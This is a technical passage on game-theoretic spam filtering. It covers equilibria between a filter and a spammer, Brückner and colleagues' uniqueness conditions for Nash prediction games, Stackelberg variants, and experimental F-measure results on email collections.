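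An equilibrium still exists if the adversary may randomise. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues prove in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) that the learner does not need to randomise when the loss is bounded and convex in the weights, and the set of weights is convex. The best single classifier then guarantees the same loss that the adversary can force by choosing a random attack in advance. The squared loss is bounded if the weights and the size of the messages are limited. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) has a similar result for convex classes of classifiers, including linear ones on fixed features.

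Under the logistic loss, the adversary can replace its random mix of edits to each message with their average. All the edits in the mix bring the message to the same lowest margin, so their average does too, and the learner's gradient stays the same. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium. Under the squared loss, the mix may contain both edits that raise a message's margin as far as possible and edits that lower it as far as possible, and their average causes less loss than either. This can happen only if some message has a margin of exactly 1 under the learner's equilibrium weights. If none does, all the edits to a message move its margin in the same direction, so averaging works and the squared-loss game also has a pure equilibrium.

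Margins of exactly 1 are common because the worst-case loss has a kink there, and minimisation often ends at a kink. In the earlier example with one spam message, (1.5, 0.5), and one legitimate message, (0.5, 1.5), both margins were exactly 1 for every ℓ∞ budget below 0.5. Without a limit on the weights, that game has no pure equilibrium, because however the adversary alters the two messages, some pair of weights fits both with zero loss, and the adversary can then raise the loss with another edit. The same is true whenever the learner has enough words to fit the messages with zero loss after every permitted attack.

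Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, drop the restriction to linear classifiers and let the learner assign any score to any input. They show that the order of moves does not matter if the loss never increases with the margin and approaches zero at large margins, which is true of the logistic loss but not the squared loss. A best score function exists only if scores can be infinite, for the same reason that the game with one message has no best weight. They also prove that some attacks are the strongest possible against every score function that minimises the worst-case loss. This might explain why an attack designed for one classifier often works on another.

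### When the players count errors

If the players care about errors instead of a surrogate loss, penalizing the adversary for pointless edits can determine whether a pure equilibrium exists. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary with a hard limit on each edit and a small penalty on either the share of inputs it moves or the average distance it moves them. No pure equilibrium exists under either penalty when the classifier can have any continuous score function. The adversary moves only inputs close enough to the decision boundary to reach it, which leaves a strip beside the boundary without its usual inputs. The learner then does better by changing its label in that strip, and the attack is no longer the best one.

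Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that a pure equilibrium does exist without the penalty if the learner may use any classifier. Pinot and colleagues give an example with two classes that form overlapping bell curves. The adversary pushes every input towards the boundary as far as the budget allows, even inputs that cannot reach it, and the boundary stays where it was. They call this equilibrium trivial because it depends on an adversary who is indifferent to wasted effort. That assumption does not fit a spammer who loses sales when he garbles his message.

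Papers also differ on what counts as a "pure" strategy. Pydi and Jog's adversary chooses a whole altered distribution, so it may send identical messages to different places. Meunier and colleagues count that as randomising.

Meunier and colleagues give an example in which both players have to randomise. Half of the data are at 0 with label −1, and a quarter each are at −1 and 1 with label +1. The adversary can move any point by up to 1, and the learner has two classifiers, one that answers +1 below −0.5 and one that answers +1 above 0.5. The adversary can make either classifier wrong on every point. If the learner chooses between them with a fair coin, the adversary has to guess which way to move the points at 0 and succeeds half the time, so the error rate falls to 3/4. If the adversary always moved those points the same way, the learner could choose the classifier that this doesn't fool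 and lower the error rate to 1/2, so the adversary has to toss a coin too.

Randomising helps in this example because the list of classifiers is short. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong only on the points at 0, so its error rate is 1/2 under any attack. No classifier can do better, because the adversary can move half of the points at 0 to each side, where they meet an equal number of points with the opposite label.

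For a bounded loss, Meunier and colleagues prove that the order of moves doesn't matter when both players may randomise. Their proof covers the 0–1 loss for continuous scores if a margin of zero counts as an error. In general, the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria, in which the learner could gain at most an arbitrarily small amount by changing strategy. An exact equilibrium exists if some mixture of classifiers attains the lowest possible worst-case loss, which always happens when there are finitely many classifiers.

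Pinot and colleagues also prove that mixing any classifier, with suitable probabilities, with the best reply to the adversary's attack on it lowers the worst-case risk against their penalised adversary. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, a mixture of two neural networks classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained network. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) developed an attack on such mixtures and concluded that their reported gains give a false sense of security, so the 55% is probably too high. Meunier and colleagues measured a much smaller gain on the same dataset, a little over one percentage point.

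### Training that never settles

In the squared-loss game with ε = 0.2, the players cycle endlessly without finding an equilibrium if they take turns giving the best reply to each other's last move. Against w = 1.25 the adversary plays +0.2, the learner replies with 0.833, the adversary switches to −0.2, and the learner returns to 1.25. The worst-case loss alternates between 0.25 and 0.111 and never reaches 0.04.

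Taking turns can also fail when a pure equilibrium exists. In the example of the logistic loss with B = 5, setting ε to 1.5 lets the adversary reverse the sign of the feature. Against w = 5 it changes x from 1 to −0.5, and the learner replies with w = −5. The adversary then changes x to 2.5, and the learner goes back to w = 5. The equilibrium is w = 0 and δ = −1. This δ sets the feature to 0, so the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693 whatever weight the learner chooses.

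Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that alternating play can also fail to converge in a larger game. Their learner minimises the hinge loss plus a squared ℓ2 penalty on the weights, and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget. The features are independent given the label, and each feature's mean has the same size but opposite sign in the two classes. A feature is non-robust if the budget is at least as large as the size of its mean. When the players take turns, a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature either switches sign or becomes zero in the next round. If there are enough non-robust features and the penalty is strong enough, the weights never converge.

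A pure equilibrium exists, and the learner's weights are the same in every equilibrium. The adversary shifts the average of each non-robust feature to exactly zero, and the learner gives those features zero weight. Balcan and colleagues also prove that the learner ignores these features if it substitutes the formula for the worst edit into the loss and minimises the result directly.

One experiment compared taking turns with direct minimisation on artificial data with 2,000 features. One feature matched the label 70% of the time, and the others were individually weak, non-robust signals that together identified the label. Taking turns produced a filter that was right on all the clean data and none of the attacked data, while direct minimisation produced one that was right on 70% of each. On images of handwritten 0s and 1s, with an attack budget of about a quarter of the brightness range,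 direct minimisation reached about 80% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, and taking turns reached about 20%.

The gap between the two methods on the images depended on how many gradient steps the learner took per attack. With one step, they did about equally well. With two, accuracy from taking turns dropped by 10 percentage points, and with three by almost 20. This fits Danskin's theorem, which implies that a single step against a fresh worst-case attack follows the gradient of the worst-case loss. That loss is convex for a linear filter. Further steps fit the filter to an outdated attack.

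Small steps do not guarantee that the players reach the equilibrium if the adversary takes them too, instead of finding its best reply each time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which one player picks a to minimise the product ab and the other picks b to maximise it. The equilibrium is a = b = 0. If both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size η, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), so they slowly spiral outwards.

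## When do filter and spammer have a unique equilibrium if they move at once?

In Brückner and colleagues' Nash prediction game, the spammer wants to get his mail delivered without ruining his sales pitch, not just to hurt the filter. The filter and the spammer commit simultaneously, and under certain conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which neither randomises. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) contrasts this approach, which fixes the form of the classifier in advance, with non-zero-sum models whose equilibria are mixed.

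Simultaneous moves suit spam filtering better when neither side has much time to react to the other. Brückner (2012), in *Prediction Games*, gives the example of a provider that screens its own customers' outgoing mail. A spammer who guesses wrong about the filter loses his account before he can adapt, and if the provider lets his mail out, other providers may block its server. If the spammer can study the filter before he writes, a leader–follower game is the better model. Brückner also treats each campaign as a separate game, because spammers rent networks of hijacked computers by the campaign and want each one to be profitable.

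### What each player pays

Suppose there are n training messages. The data generator changes message xᵢ by δᵢ, so its score becomes zᵢ = w·(xᵢ + δᵢ). With the penalties that Brückner and colleagues use, the costs are:

learner: Σ c₋₁,ᵢ ℓ₋₁(zᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ₋₁ · ½‖w‖²

data generator: Σ c₊₁,ᵢ ℓ₊₁(zᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ₊₁ · (1/n) Σ ½‖δᵢ‖²

The subscripts −1 and +1 stand for the learner and the data generator, not for the labels. Each player has a loss ℓ and a penalty strength ρ. Each player's cost factors c are positive, add up to 1, and weight each message by how much it matters to that player. To a provider, a lost business letter may matter far more than a spam message that gets through the filter, while the spammer cares only about his own mail.

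The players' losses do not cancel out, so the game is not zero-sum. With the logistic losses, log(1 + exp(−yz)) for the learner and log(1 + exp(z)) for the data generator, a spam message with score 0 gives each player a loss of 0.693, for a total of 1.386. At score 3 the total is 3.10. For a legitimate message the losses are identical, since neither the provider nor an honest sender wants the filter to block it. The penalties add another common interest, because both players' penalties fall if the spammer makes smaller edits and the learner needs smaller weights.

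### The trouble with several equilibria

Common interests can produce more than one equilibrium. A game with one spam message and one feature is enough to show this. The feature has the value 4.5, the spammer changes it to u, and the learner picks a weight w. Both use the logistic losses, with ρ₋₁ = 0.01 and ρ₊₁ = 1. Setting each player's derivative to zero gives two equations:

0.01w = u/(1 + exp(wu)) and 4.5 − u = w/(1 + exp(−wu))

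Each cost is strictly convex in the player's own choice, so every solution is an equilibrium. There are three:

| Weight w | Edited feature u | Score | Learner's cost | Spammer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.26 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 0.36 | 10.6 |
| 4.07 | 0.67 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 10.1 |
| 1.87 | 2.64 | 4.9 | 0.02 | 6.7 |

In the top row, the learner puts a large weight on the feature, so the spammer removes nearly all of the feature. Because so little is left, the learner needs the large weight. In the bottom row, a small weight gives the spammer less reason to edit, and a small weight is enough to recognise a lightly edited message. Both players prefer the bottom row, but neither can get there from the top row by changing strategy alone. Brückner plots another game with three equilibria, one of which is also worse for both players than another.

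The worse danger is that the players act on different equilibria. If the learner picks 1.87 and the spammer cuts the feature to 0.27, the score is only 0.5 and the learner's cost is 0.49, higher than in any equilibrium. If the learner picks 5.26 and the spammer leaves the feature at 2.64, the score is 13.9 and the spammer's cost is 15.6, also higher than in any equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues therefore argue that playing an equilibrium strategy is rational only if the equilibrium is unique. Even then, each player must know the other's cost function and options, and both must minimise their own costs.

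### Conditions for at least one equilibrium

An equilibrium exists if three conditions hold:

- Both losses are convex in the score and have continuous second derivatives.
- Both penalties are strongly convex, meaning that their curvature is at least some positive amount in every direction.
- The weights and the edited messages come from closed, bounded and convex sets.

Each player then has exactly one best reply to any choice the other makes, and that reply changes continuously with the other's choice. If each player chooses a single number, each pair of choices is a point in a square. The learner's best replies form a curve from the bottom of the square to the top, and the spammer's form a curve from left to right, so the two must cross. Every crossing is an equilibrium. The spammer's best reply changes continuously because he minimises a convex function, whereas the adversary in the zero-sum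 game with the squared loss maximised one, which made his best reply jump.

The logistic and squared losses meet the smoothness condition, but the hinge loss does not because it has a kink. The condition on the sets is awkward for features that record whether a word is present, since no real message has a value between 0 and 1 for such a feature. Brückner and colleagues let these features take fractional values. They expect this to make the filter somewhat too defensive, though less so than a worst-case filter.

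### Conditions for exactly one

For uniqueness, the theorem adds conditions on how the two cost functions relate:

- Both losses have the same second derivative at every score, for either label.
- The penalties are strong enough: ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ > τ² c₋₁ᵀc₊₁/(λ₋₁λ₊₁).
- Either the two players have the same cost factors, or the penalty for editing one message does not depend on the edits to the others.

In the inequality, c₋₁ᵀc₊₁ is the sum over all messages of the learner's cost factor times the data generator's. The numbers λ₋₁ and λ₊₁ are the smallest curvatures of the two penalties before multiplication by ρ. For the squared ℓ2 penalties above, they are 1 and 1/n. The number τ depends on the slopes of the losses with respect to the score:

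τ = the largest value of ½|ℓ₋₁′ + ℓ₊₁′| over all permitted scores and both labels

The proof begins by putting the gradients of the players' costs into one vector, g, with each player's gradient taken with respect to that player's own choice. Suppose A and B are two different equilibria. At A, neither player can save by moving towards B, so g(A)·(B − A) ≥ 0. At B, neither can save by moving towards A, so g(B)·(A − B) ≥ 0. Adding these gives (g(A) − g(B))·(A − B) ≤ 0. If g is strictly monotone, which means that this product is positive for any two different points, there cannot be two equilibria. The mathematician J. Ben Rosen proved this criterion in 1965. (The full proof also multiplies the players' gradients by positive constants to allow for different cost factors.)

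To check monotonicity, take the game with one message and one feature again. Let the weight change at rate a and the edited feature u at rate b. Then g is strictly monotone if the following expression is positive whenever a and b are not both zero:

ℓ″(au + bw)² + ρ₋₁a² + (ℓ₋₁′ + ℓ₊₁′)ab + ρ₊₁b²

The first term is never negative, because both losses are convex and share the second derivative ℓ″. If the second derivatives differed, the curvature terms would no longer form a perfect square and could be negative in some directions. The sum of the remaining three terms is positive for every a and b exactly when (ℓ₋₁′ + ℓ₊₁′)² < 4ρ₋₁ρ₊₁. Requiring this at every score gives ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ > τ², which is the theorem's inequality for one message. The calculation for many messages follows the same outline, with a bound that includes the cost factors and the curvatures of the penalties.

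A unique equilibrium is easier to guarantee when the players' interests conflict. If a higher score helps one player exactly as much as it hurts the other, the slopes cancel and any positive penalties are enough to guarantee it. The slopes add up when both players gain or both lose, so the penalties must then be large enough to outweigh them.

The condition depends on the penalty strengths only through their product. If the spammer can edit messages with little penalty, so that ρ₊₁ is small, the learner has to compensate with a larger ρ₋₁. Brückner and colleagues find this reasonable, since stronger regularisation is needed anyway when the training data poorly resemble future mail. The required product also depends on the cost factors. With 400 messages of equal importance to both players, n c₋₁ᵀc₊₁ is 1. If both players put nearly all their weight on the same 200 messages, it rises to about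 2, and the required product roughly doubles.

#### The mistake in the 2009 theorem

In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer published a theorem with much weaker conditions. It required convex, twice differentiable losses, one rising and the other falling with the score, and strictly convex penalties of any strength. It did not cover the squared loss, which both falls and rises. Kanzow, who became a co-author of the 2012 paper, found a flaw in the proof.

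The proof split the matrix of derivatives of g into two parts, showed that each had positive eigenvalues, and concluded that the whole matrix was positive definite, which would make g strictly monotone. But the sum of two matrices with positive eigenvalues can have eigenvalues that are not positive. Positive eigenvalues also don't guarantee that a matrix is positive definite unless it is symmetric, and this one generally is not. For example, the matrix J with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) has only the eigenvalue 1, but for d = (1, −1), d·Jd = 1 − 4 + 1 = −2.

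The 2012 paper calls the earlier claim "unproven", but it is also false. The game above with three equilibria satisfies every condition of the 2009 theorem, provided the permitted weights and edits include all three equilibria. The product of the game's penalties is 0.01, well below what the corrected theorem requires.

The conditions for uniqueness differ in other games. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, let both players choose probability distributions instead of fixed weights and edits, partly because spammers often paste random dictionary words into their messages. They also derive uniqueness from Rosen's criterion, but apply it to expected costs. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), two language models, an attacker and a defender, play a non-zero-sum game. The defender's best strategy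 does not depend on the attacker's, so the equilibrium is unique if each player's objective is strongly concave in that player's own strategy.

### Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine

When the filter and the spammer both have logistic losses, the game yields a classifier that Brückner and colleagues call Nash logistic regression. Both losses have the second derivative 1/((1 + exp(z))(1 + exp(−z))), so their curvatures match.

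For a spam message, the learner's slope is −1/(1 + exp(z)) and the data generator's is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). They partly cancel, and half their sum stays between −½ and ½. For a legitimate message, both slopes are 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so half their sum can approach 1 but never reaches it. Therefore τ is below 1 however large the weights and messages may be. With equal cost factors, the general inequality reduces to a simple condition:

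ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ ≥ 1

The condition for a unique equilibrium does not depend on the sizes of the balls that contain the weights and messages. The authors can therefore make these notional limits as large as they like without making the condition stricter.

The bound is as high as 1 because the senders of legitimate mail can edit their messages. If they could not, only the spam would contribute to the sum of slopes. With half the messages spam, the same proof would only require the product to exceed 1/8.

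The second classifier in the paper is the Nash support vector machine. An ordinary support vector machine, or SVM, minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights. Messages well on the right side of the boundary have no slope under the hinge loss, so the solution depends on only some of the training messages, whereas under the logistic loss it depends on all of them. To keep this advantage without the kink, Brückner and colleagues introduce a trigonometric loss. For a chosen width s, it is

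- −m for margins below −s
- (s − m)/2 − (s/π)cos(πm/(2s)) for margins from −s to s
- 0 for margins above s

With s = 1, the loss is 1 at margin −1, 0.18 at margin 0 and 0 at margin 1. τ can equal 1, so the condition becomes the strict inequality ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ > 1. Again, the size of the balls does not matter.

### What happens with squared losses

Brückner and colleagues' theorem applies to the game with squared losses, although they do not work out that case. The learner's loss is (1 − yz)², and the natural counterpart for the data generator is (z + 1)², which is lowest when the filter gives a message a score of −1. Both second derivatives are 2, so the curvatures match.

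The slopes are 2(z − y) for the learner and 2(z + 1) for the data generator. Half the absolute value of their sum is |2z + 1 − y|, which is |2z| for spam and |2z + 2| for legitimate mail. Suppose that the squared ℓ2 lengths of both the weights and the messages are at most κ. The score then lies between −κ and κ, so τ = 2κ + 2, which occurs when a legitimate message has the score κ. With equal cost factors, the theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium if

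ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ > (2κ + 2)²

For κ = 10 the right-hand side is 484, compared with 1 for the logistic losses. A message with 100 different words, each recorded as present, has a squared length of 100. If the squared length of the weights is also limited to 100, the right-hand side is 202² = 40,804. To get the guarantee, a learner would have to penalise the weights very heavily or assume that the spammer faces a very heavy penalty for editing.

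The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is far stricter than it needs to be for a single message. In a game with one message and one feature, the derivative of each player's objective with respect to that player's own choice must be zero at an equilibrium. Eliminating w from the two resulting equations gives the original feature as a function of the edited one. Each original value has exactly one equilibrium if this function always increases, but some values have several if it decreases anywhere. The table shows how large ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ must be for every original value to have a unique equilibrium when the limits on weights and messages are too wide to matter.

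| Losses | One spam message | One legitimate message | Sufficient by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | about 0.02 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Squared | 17/27 ≈ 0.63 | 4 | above (2κ + 2)² |

For squared losses, the theorem's bound goes to infinity as the balls grow, but the product these small games need does not. The theorem uses the steepest slopes anywhere in the permitted range, whereas at an equilibrium the learner has already adjusted the weight, and a lone legitimate message never has a large positive score.

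Part of the difference between the losses is scale. Dividing both squared losses by 4 gives them the same slopes at score 0 as the logistic losses. The required products in the small games then fall to about 0.04 and 0.25, close to the logistic ones, and the theorem's bound at κ = 10 falls from 484 to about 30. With many messages, a filter cannot fit each one separately, and some may keep large scores of the wrong sign. Squared losses have steep slopes at such scores, so the small games do not show that weak penalties are enough in practice. The logistic losses have a guarantee that holds for any data.

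### Computing the equilibrium

Letting the players take turns can fail to find the equilibrium even when it is unique. Brückner and colleagues use two other methods, which both converge under the theorem's conditions.

One method for finding the equilibrium adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best reply while the other does not change. This total, weighted by the players' cost factors, is zero at an equilibrium and positive elsewhere, so the method minimises it. At each step it finds both best replies and moves both players part of the way towards them, far enough to reduce the total. It usually needs only a few steps, but each step requires solving several optimisation problems.

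The other method, extragradient descent, takes a trial step along both players' gradients, recomputes the gradients there, and uses them to take the actual step from the starting point. In the game where one player chooses a to minimise ab and the other chooses b to maximise it, ordinary steps of size 0.5 multiply the distance from the equilibrium by 1.118 each time. With a trial step, the factor is √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5⁴) ≈ 0.90, so the players spiral inwards instead of outwards. Each step takes little computation, but on spam data the method often needed several thousand steps.

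To test the uniqueness condition, the authors drew 400 emails at random, ran both methods from random starting points, and repeated this ten times for each pair of penalties. The methods always reached the same weights, up to rounding error, when ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ was at least 1, and also when it was a quarter of the required value. With much weaker penalties, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. Agreement between runs does not prove that no other equilibrium exists, but it suggests that the bound is conservative for real mail as well as for a single message.

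### How the equilibrium filters did on real spam

The experiments used four collections of email, each in chronological order. The largest had 169,612 messages from 2007 to 2010 and came from an email service provider. The others had 128,117 messages from mailing lists and a spam trap, 108,178 private messages, and the 75,496 messages of the public TREC 2007 corpus. According to Brückner, between 65% and 77% of the messages in each collection were spam. The filters trained on samples of 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. They were scored by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks).

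#### Against an equilibrium attack

In one experiment, a simulated spammer drew its own sample of 400 old messages and altered them according to its equilibrium strategy, while the learner trained on a different sample. The table shows the average F-measure over 100 repetitions for ordinary logistic regression and Nash logistic regression.

| Collection | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attack | Nash, no attack | Nash, attack |
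|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESP | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter did better under attack on all four collections and worse without an attack. On the ESP mail, its F-measure was 0.033 lower without an attack and 0.013 higher under attack, so an operator who cared only about the average F-measure would prefer it only if they expected this attack more than about 70% of the time. On the mailing lists, its F-measure was 0.003 lower without an attack and 0.018 higher under attack, so expecting the attack about 15% of the time would be enough.

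The Nash support vector machine offered a better trade-off on the ESP mail. It scored 0.939 with and without the attack, while the ordinary SVM fell from 0.955 to 0.928 under attack.

This test favours the Nash filters, because the attack is exactly the one they are designed to counter. Brückner and colleagues call the setting semi-artificial and say they cannot be certain that real spammers play an equilibrium.

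#### Against the spam that came later

In a more demanding experiment, filters were trained on old mail and tested on mail that arrived later. The later mail in each collection was divided into 20 consecutive periods, and the filters were compared in each period with a paired t-test, using 20 training samples. This gives 80 comparisons for each pair of filters.

Nash logistic regression was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. The Nash support vector machine beat the ordinary one 65 to 2, and it beat Nash logistic regression 30 to 22. The 80 comparisons are not independent, because neighbouring periods contain similar mail and the same trained filters were used on all of them. The advantage was largest on the ESP mail and slight on TREC 2007, which covers too short a time for the spam to have changed much.

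The experiment also included Invar-SVM, a filter that assumes the spammer will delete up to 25 words from each spam message, choosing those that hurt the filter most. It lost to Nash logistic regression 57 to 5. It also lost 30 to 20 to the ordinary SVM, which ignores the spammer, so modeling the spammer wrongly was no better than not modeling the spammer at all. The comparison with Nash logistic regression does not isolate the effect of dropping the zero-sum assumption, because the two filters differ in the edits they allow the spammer as well as in the motive they assume.

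The edits at the equilibrium look more like what a spammer would do. On the ESP mail, the data generator in Nash logistic regression added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and deleted 31.2. It added only 0.7 words to each legitimate message and deleted 1.0, although the model allowed larger changes. A legitimate sender whose mail already gets through has little to gain from rewriting it.

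These gains required more computing time, with the method based on best replies taking up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. The benefit also shrank as the training set grew towards 3,200 messages, so the game is most useful to a learner with little data. Recent training mail gave almost no indication of the right value for the spammer's penalty ρ₊₁, so it was set by hand, at 8 for Nash logistic regression.

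#### Does it matter that the costs are not zero-sum?

Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 experiments come closer to answering this. They compared the equilibrium filter with one that kept the ℓ2 penalties but gave the spammer the exact negative of the learner's logistic loss. The two did not differ significantly on 40,000 private emails, and the filter with opposed losses did slightly better on 65,000 public ones. Both beat logistic regression, the SVM and Invar-SVM. So when all spam messages mattered equally, modeling the spammer as trying to get through rather than to hurt the filter brought no measurable benefit.

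The result changed when the players valued messages differently. In another test, the provider paid to store every message it did not recognise as spam, in proportion to its size, while the spammer lost the same amount for every spam message the filter blocked. At almost every threshold, the equilibrium filter, which could take both players' costs into account, offered the best trade-off between storage and the share of legitimate mail delivered, often by several standard errors. Logistic regression and the SVM improved when they took the provider's storage costs into account, but they still did worse than the equilibrium filter.

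## What changes when the spammer can see the filter first?

In the Nash game, the spammer has to guess what the filter looks like, but a spammer who can send test messages to his own account does not. Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game keeps the same cost functions but lets the spammer see the learner's weights before he edits his mail.

Brückner explains that the learner must still know the spammer's costs and options, but the spammer only needs to find the best edits against a filter he can see. He does not have to work out an equilibrium or trust that the learner is playing one.

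### One optimisation problem inside another

For every filter it considers, the learner has to work out how the spammer would respond and then calculate its own cost on the edited mail. Its problem therefore has two levels:

choose w to minimise the learner's cost at (w, δ), where δ minimises the spammer's cost given w

Unlike the worst-case adversary, the spammer here makes only the edits that are best for himself. Finding the optimum of such two-level problems is NP-hard in general, even when every objective and constraint is linear.

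If the spammer has exactly one best response to each filter, the learner never does worse by leading than it would in a Nash equilibrium, because it could always commit to the equilibrium weights and the spammer would reply with the equilibrium edits. Often it can do better. In the previous section's game with three equilibria, where one spam message has a feature value of 4.5, a learner who leads picks a weight of about 1.52, and the spammer reduces the feature to 3.00. The learner's cost is 0.022, compared with 0.025 in the best of the three equilibria, where the weight is 1.87. The spammer's cost also falls, from 6.7 to 5.7. The learner chooses a smaller weight when it leads because it takes into account that a larger weight provokes a larger edit, whereas it treats the edit as given when the players move simultaneously. Leading also prevents the players from acting on different equilibria,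 because the spammer responds to the weight he sees.

### From a whole message to one number

Brückner and Scheffer found a case in which the spammer's problem nearly solves itself. With the squared ℓ2 penalty, his cost for a single message x is

c ℓ(w·(x + δ)) + (ρ₊₁/n) ½‖δ‖²

where c is his cost factor for the message and ℓ is his loss. Any edit δ splits into a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles leaves the score unchanged but adds to the penalty, so the spammer leaves it out. His edit is therefore a multiple of the weights, δ = τw, and only the number τ remains to be found. Setting the derivative of his cost to zero gives

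τ = −(n/ρ₊₁) c ℓ′(z), where z = w·x + τ‖w‖² is the score after the edit

With 400 training messages and the 541,713 words in the ESP collection, the spammer has to choose about 217 million numbers before the reduction and 400 after it. The learner can then add the τ's to its own problem as extra variables, with one equation for each message, and a general-purpose solver can handle the enlarged problem.

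The theorem behind this reduction requires the spammer's loss to be convex and continuously differentiable, which ensures that he has exactly one best response. It also assumes he can choose any feature vector, including one with negative word counts. If counts couldn't be negative, his response would change abruptly whenever a count reached zero, and the learner's objective would have kinks at those points.

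Even the reduced problem is generally not convex. Brückner and Scheffer solve it with sequential quadratic programming (SQP) or a similar method, which may stop at a filter that is only locally optimal. With squared losses, several methods find the global optimum, including the one in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026).

### Three kinds of spammer

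The slope of the spammer's loss determines how far he moves each message. In the examples below, all messages have the same cost factor, 1/n, so τ = −ℓ′(z)/ρ₊₁.

#### Linear loss

If the spammer's loss is the score itself, its slope is always 1. This makes him the penalised spammer from the first section, who lowers every score by the same amount, κ = ‖w‖²/ρ₊₁. With weights (2, 1, −2) and ρ₊₁ = 3, κ is 9/3 = 3.

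With the hinge loss, this game produces a support vector machine (SVM) with uneven margins, an existing method. An ordinary SVM incurs no loss on spam that scores at least 1 or on legitimate mail that scores at most −1. In this game, those thresholds apply after the edits, which lower scores by κ. To incur no loss, spam must therefore start at 1 + κ or higher, while legitimate mail may start as high as κ − 1. As ρ₊₁ grows, κ shrinks to zero and the method approaches an ordinary SVM.

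In the example, spam must start at 4 or higher, while legitimate mail may start as high as 2. A legitimate message with a score of 2 has no training loss only because the loss is calculated as if its sender had edited it down to −1. If the sender changes nothing, the filter blocks the message.

Any non-convexity in this problem also comes from the legitimate senders. If the learner uses the logistic loss, its loss on spam is log(1 + exp(−w·x + κ)), which is convex in the weights because κ is. Its loss on legitimate mail is log(1 + exp(w·x − κ)), which may not be convex. Adding κ to that loss gives log(exp(κ) + exp(w·x)), which is convex again. If half the mail is legitimate, the learner's penalty on the weights provides enough of this extra term when ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ is at least 1. The same condition guarantees a unique equilibrium for Nash logistic regression.

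#### Logistic loss

With the logistic loss, unlike the linear one, the spammer has little to gain from editing messages that already get through. The slope is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so the score after the edit now appears on both sides of the equation:

z = w·x − κ/(1 + exp(−z))

There is no formula for z, but there is exactly one solution, because z + κ/(1 + exp(−z)) always increases with z. The drop in the score is always between 0 and κ. The table compares the two losses for κ = 3.

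| Original score | After edit, linear loss | After edit, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −6 | −3.13 |
| 0 | −3 | −0.88 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.13 |

Under the logistic loss, a message with a score of −3 barely changes because it already passes the filter. Most legitimate mail also passes already, so the model no longer depends on honest senders rewriting their messages.

The movement penalty also gives the learner a reason to keep its weights small. Doubling the weights doubles the original scores but quadruples κ. The message in the third row then starts with a score of 6 and κ = 12, and the edit lowers its score to exactly 0, compared with 0.88 with the original weights. With weights ten times the original size, its score ends at −2.1 and the message gets through.

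#### Worst-case loss

In a zero-sum game, the spammer's loss is the negative of the learner's. If the learner's loss is convex, the spammer's is concave, so the theorem no longer applies unless the loss is a straight line. The best edit still lies along w, but the equation for τ can have several solutions, some of which are not best responses.

The movement penalty can compensate for this if the weights are small. The curvature of the logistic loss is at most ¼, so the spammer's total cost stays convex as long as ‖w‖² is at most 4ρ₊₁. With ρ₊₁ = 3, this limit is 12. The weights (2, 1, −2) satisfy it because their squared norm is 9, but doubling them raises ‖w‖² to 36. If the learner uses the squared loss, the limit on ‖w‖² is only ρ₊₁/2. Above that limit, the spammer's gain grows faster than his penalty, so a larger edit is always better and he has no best one.

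To avoid these difficulties, Brückner and Scheffer replace the penalty with a hard limit on how far each message may move. The two versions are not equivalent for a fixed limit, although Brückner and Scheffer present them that way, because only a spammer facing the penalty makes larger edits when the filter's weights grow. With the hinge loss, the version with the limit is a form of Invar-SVM.

### How the three filters did on later spam

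Brückner and Scheffer tested all three versions on later mail from the same four collections as in the Nash experiments, again with 80 comparisons for each pair of filters. The learner always used the logistic loss. To speed up training, they described each message with at most 400 numbers, which give its position along the principal components of the training mail. The table shows how many comparisons each filter won and lost by a statistically significant margin.

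| Filter | vs logistic regression | vs SVM | vs Invar-SVM | vs Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic-loss spammer | 57–5 | 69–6 | 30–18 | 16–14 |
| Linear-loss spammer | 48–6 | 54–6 | 23–20 | 17–33 |
| Worst-case spammer | 29–0 | 50–8 | 10–39 | 2–57 |
| Nash logistic regression | 72–0 | 72–0 | 40–6 | – |

The logistic version also beat the worst-case one 48 to 9 and the linear one 23 to 10. The logistic and linear filters have the same features, learner's loss and type of penalty, so comparing them is the cleanest test of the spammer's loss. The result favours the logistic loss, but 47 of the 80 comparisons showed no significant difference, and the linear version was slightly ahead on the ESP collection.

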